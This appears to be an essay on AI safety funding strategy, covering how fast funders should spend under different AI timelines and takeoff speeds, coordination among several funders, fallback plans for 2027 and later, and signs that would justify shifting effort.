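Donors also have to decide how much to spend before they know how fast takeoff will be. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used an early model to recommend spending at most 3% of the available money each year if the median date for human-level AI was around 2050. The recommendation rose to 5% a year if that date was only a decade away, and fell to nothing for the first 50 years if it was a century away.

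*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model. A funder can buy safety research or influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

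| Median date for human-level AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

In the table, a harder problem is a reason to spend faster if there is little time, because leftover money would be useless. With more time, it is a reason to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% a year, up from at most 3% at the time.

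They also found that someone who expects AI soon should rarely save in case it comes late. One exception is when success is very unlikely now but a few decades of preparation would greatly improve the odds. This is a useful check on "playing to your outs", though it depends on guesses for about 40 inputs.

The model is about timelines rather than takeoff speed, but one feature applies to both. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows when AI will arrive and can spend part of its remaining money. Spending 10% of that money over the last six months made the result 36% better than having no alarm, and spending 20% over the last year made it 56% better. One reader noted that this part of the model seemed to depend on the units used for money, so the percentages deserve little trust. It still seems right that a warning is more useful to a funder that has money left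 and a plan for using it. A fast takeoff may be over before a grant can be made, whereas a slow one gives a long warning.

One reason to keep some money in reserve is that it could buy AI labor during takeoff, a possibility MacAskill and Taylor discussed again in the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). But the reserve would be useless if companies kept their best models to themselves or if nobody could choose projects in time.

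Others see stronger reasons to spend now. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because politicians are settling their positions on AI and new organizations need time to grow. Gan's model also favors early spending, in this case by AI companies. A plan that took all the extra computing power for safety from customers came within one percentage point of the best plan tested that also took some from capabilities research. If the model is right, a company could get nearly all the benefit without slowing its own research.

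### Many funders make it a game

Cook and Corlouer assumed that one funder controls all AI safety funding. With several funders, each one's best choice depends on what the others do, so the problem is a game rather than a single optimization.

Suppose two funders in the earlier example have 50 units each, and neither takes account of the other. Each concludes that it should spend all 50 on fast takeoff. Together they spend 100 units there and none on intermediate takeoff, although the best split is 74 on fast and 26 on intermediate. This mistake loses only 3% of the benefit, but ten funders making the same mistake in a small area could waste most of their money.

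Funders can also fail in the opposite way. If two of them care about the same urgent project, each may wait for the other to pay for it. The more patient funder then saves its money for later while the more worried one covers the short-term work. This may suit the patient funder, but the urgent work gets less money than both would want if they planned together.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that expect to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026, though this counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that total, so assuming a single funder is inaccurate but not unreasonable. If Coefficient knows what the other funders plan, it can do much of the balancing between fast- and slow-takeoff work by itself.

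Joint funding rounds also help, because shared evaluations at least let donors see when they are about to fund the same thing, or when each has assumed that someone else will fund it. Tallinn and Moskovitz both paid for the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $63 million across 115 grants. Lightcone Commons, which started this year, pools evaluations for several donors and expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

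### What the large funders say

Large funders mostly describe their funding by theme or region instead of by takeoff speed. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation's AI program covers biological and cyber threats, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and the Astralis Foundation focuses on Asia and Europe. It is hard to tell from these descriptions how much of the funding would still be useful in a six-month takeoff.

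Coefficient Giving comes closest to dividing its work by scenario, though it divides by timelines rather than takeoff speeds. In September 2026, its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described a team, launched the year before, that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The organization's other AI teams are organized by theme and "hedge across different possible timelines". According to the post, most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer to arrive. The post gives no budget for the short-timelines team.

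Coefficient is also spending much faster. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It said it was moving faster because AI may arrive sooner than it had thought, and because organizations that grow now will be ready if much more funding arrives. The second reason applies at any takeoff speed, but it is strongest if takeoff is slower, because those organizations would have years to use the money.

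The largest grants include work suited to each kind of takeoff. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, Irving's alignment organization, whose theoretical work could help in a fast takeoff if it finishes in time. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years to measure AI progress, which should help at any speed. For a gradual takeoff, Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* describes a new Coefficient team that will strengthen the institutions dealing with powerful AI. Watney objects to treating the arrival of AI as a single moment with a single solution.

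Roughly this mixture would follow from the rule, but outsiders can't check the proportions without the amounts for each scenario. Forethought's research note contains the advice that funders should aim at later dates than people who can start work immediately, which would support Watney's team more than a rush to fill 2027.

A shortage of grantmakers limits any plan to move money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check good projects. Manifund's figures imply about $13 million for each of the roughly 75 people at Coefficient who work on AI. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team and expects to give $250 million. Hiring grantmakers now would help at every takeoff speed, and in a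 fast takeoff there would be no time to train them.

### A plan for 2027 and a plan for later

In November 2026, Mowshowitz argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a takeoff in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. Mowshowitz also warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

The test would rule out too much if it were applied to each project separately. A ten-year effort to train Chinese safety researchers fails the first part, and a campaign for an emergency law in 2027 fails the second, but both could belong in a good portfolio. The test makes more sense for the whole field, or for an organization that controls a large part of it, which should be able to say what it would do in either case.

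Even then, the field does not clearly pass. An earlier post, *What's the short timeline plan?*, complained that there were few detailed public plans for handling AI that could replace a top researcher by 2027. Mowshowitz still had not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that year, and concluded that people needed more time. If that is right, passing the first part of the test mostly requires a realistic way to slow AI development.

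Fallbacks make a plan less fragile. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does not hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. Adding a backup for each, with a 50% chance of working, would raise the plan's chance of avoiding such a failure to 66%.

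A fallback is useful only if the main plan leaves it intact. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups the available strategies into two. Plan A is a global pause. In Plan C, the race continues, and the most careful companies use whatever lead they have for alignment research at the last safe moment before their rivals catch up. Mass publicity, educating politicians and developing technology to verify a treaty support Plan A. Plan C needs careful companies that stay ahead and have strong alignment teams.

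Alexander recommends working as hard as possible for Plan A while staying ready to carry out Plan C. He objects to people who would damage Plan C to make a pause very slightly more likely, for example by urging every concerned employee to quit. The equal-margins rule doesn't account for this kind of conflict because it applies only when work on one scenario does no harm in another. A protest that made a pause slightly more likely but emptied the companies' alignment teams could do more harm than good, even if it took almost no effort. But companies can always say that they need to stay ahead for the sake of the backup plan, so it would help if they said in advance when they would use their lead.

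### When to move effort

The inputs to this decision will change, and the field needs to decide how quickly to respond. In February 2026, for example, Jurkovic postponed the median date in his forecast for human-level AI to the end of 2029, explaining in a note on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that progress in 2025 had been slower than expected. In November, a second note returned the date to the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who spent six months retraining after the first change would have had about three months of useful work before the second.

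Reacting to every forecast therefore has serious drawbacks, but so does ignoring them all. One answer is to decide beforehand which signs would justify a change of plan. In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt basically the same. Setting a date for admitting that one may have been wrong is a good idea, but Valentine could not say exactly what "the same" would mean, and people who have given years to a cause can always find something that has changed.

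The signs in the next table are more specific. They are suggestions, and the thresholds are judgments.

| Sign | What it changes | Where to move effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress at a leading company goes from twice the old pace to four times within six months, with no faster growth in computing power | A fast takeoff becomes more likely | Projects that can finish within months |
| AI supplies several times more research labor, but progress stays near twice the old pace | A fast takeoff becomes less likely | Work for intermediate takeoffs |
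| Companies have to wait months between generations, and outsiders can verify it | A fast takeoff becomes less likely, and everyone has more time | Repeated experiments and building institutions |
| Companies put many more people on hidden problems such as deceptive behavior | Others do more relevant work | Whatever the companies still leave out |
| Safety methods keep failing on each new generation of models | Today's research becomes less relevant | New methods, and money held in reserve |
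| The leading AI companies lose most of their value | A slow takeoff becomes more likely, and money gets scarcer | Long programs with money already set aside |

In the earlier example, halving the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 15%, and adding the difference to slow takeoff, lowers fast takeoff's best share of the effort from 74% to 40%. Even that large a change in the odds leaves much of the effort on fast takeoff, so a single sign should usually move only some of the effort.

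Funders can redirect money faster than specialists can change fields. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Becoming an expert on AI supervision or Chinese politics takes much longer. Funders could therefore agree in advance on some grants that go ahead only if a particular sign appears, while most specialists keep working in their current areas. If funders published the signs, each could predict what the others would do and avoid rushing to fill the same gap.
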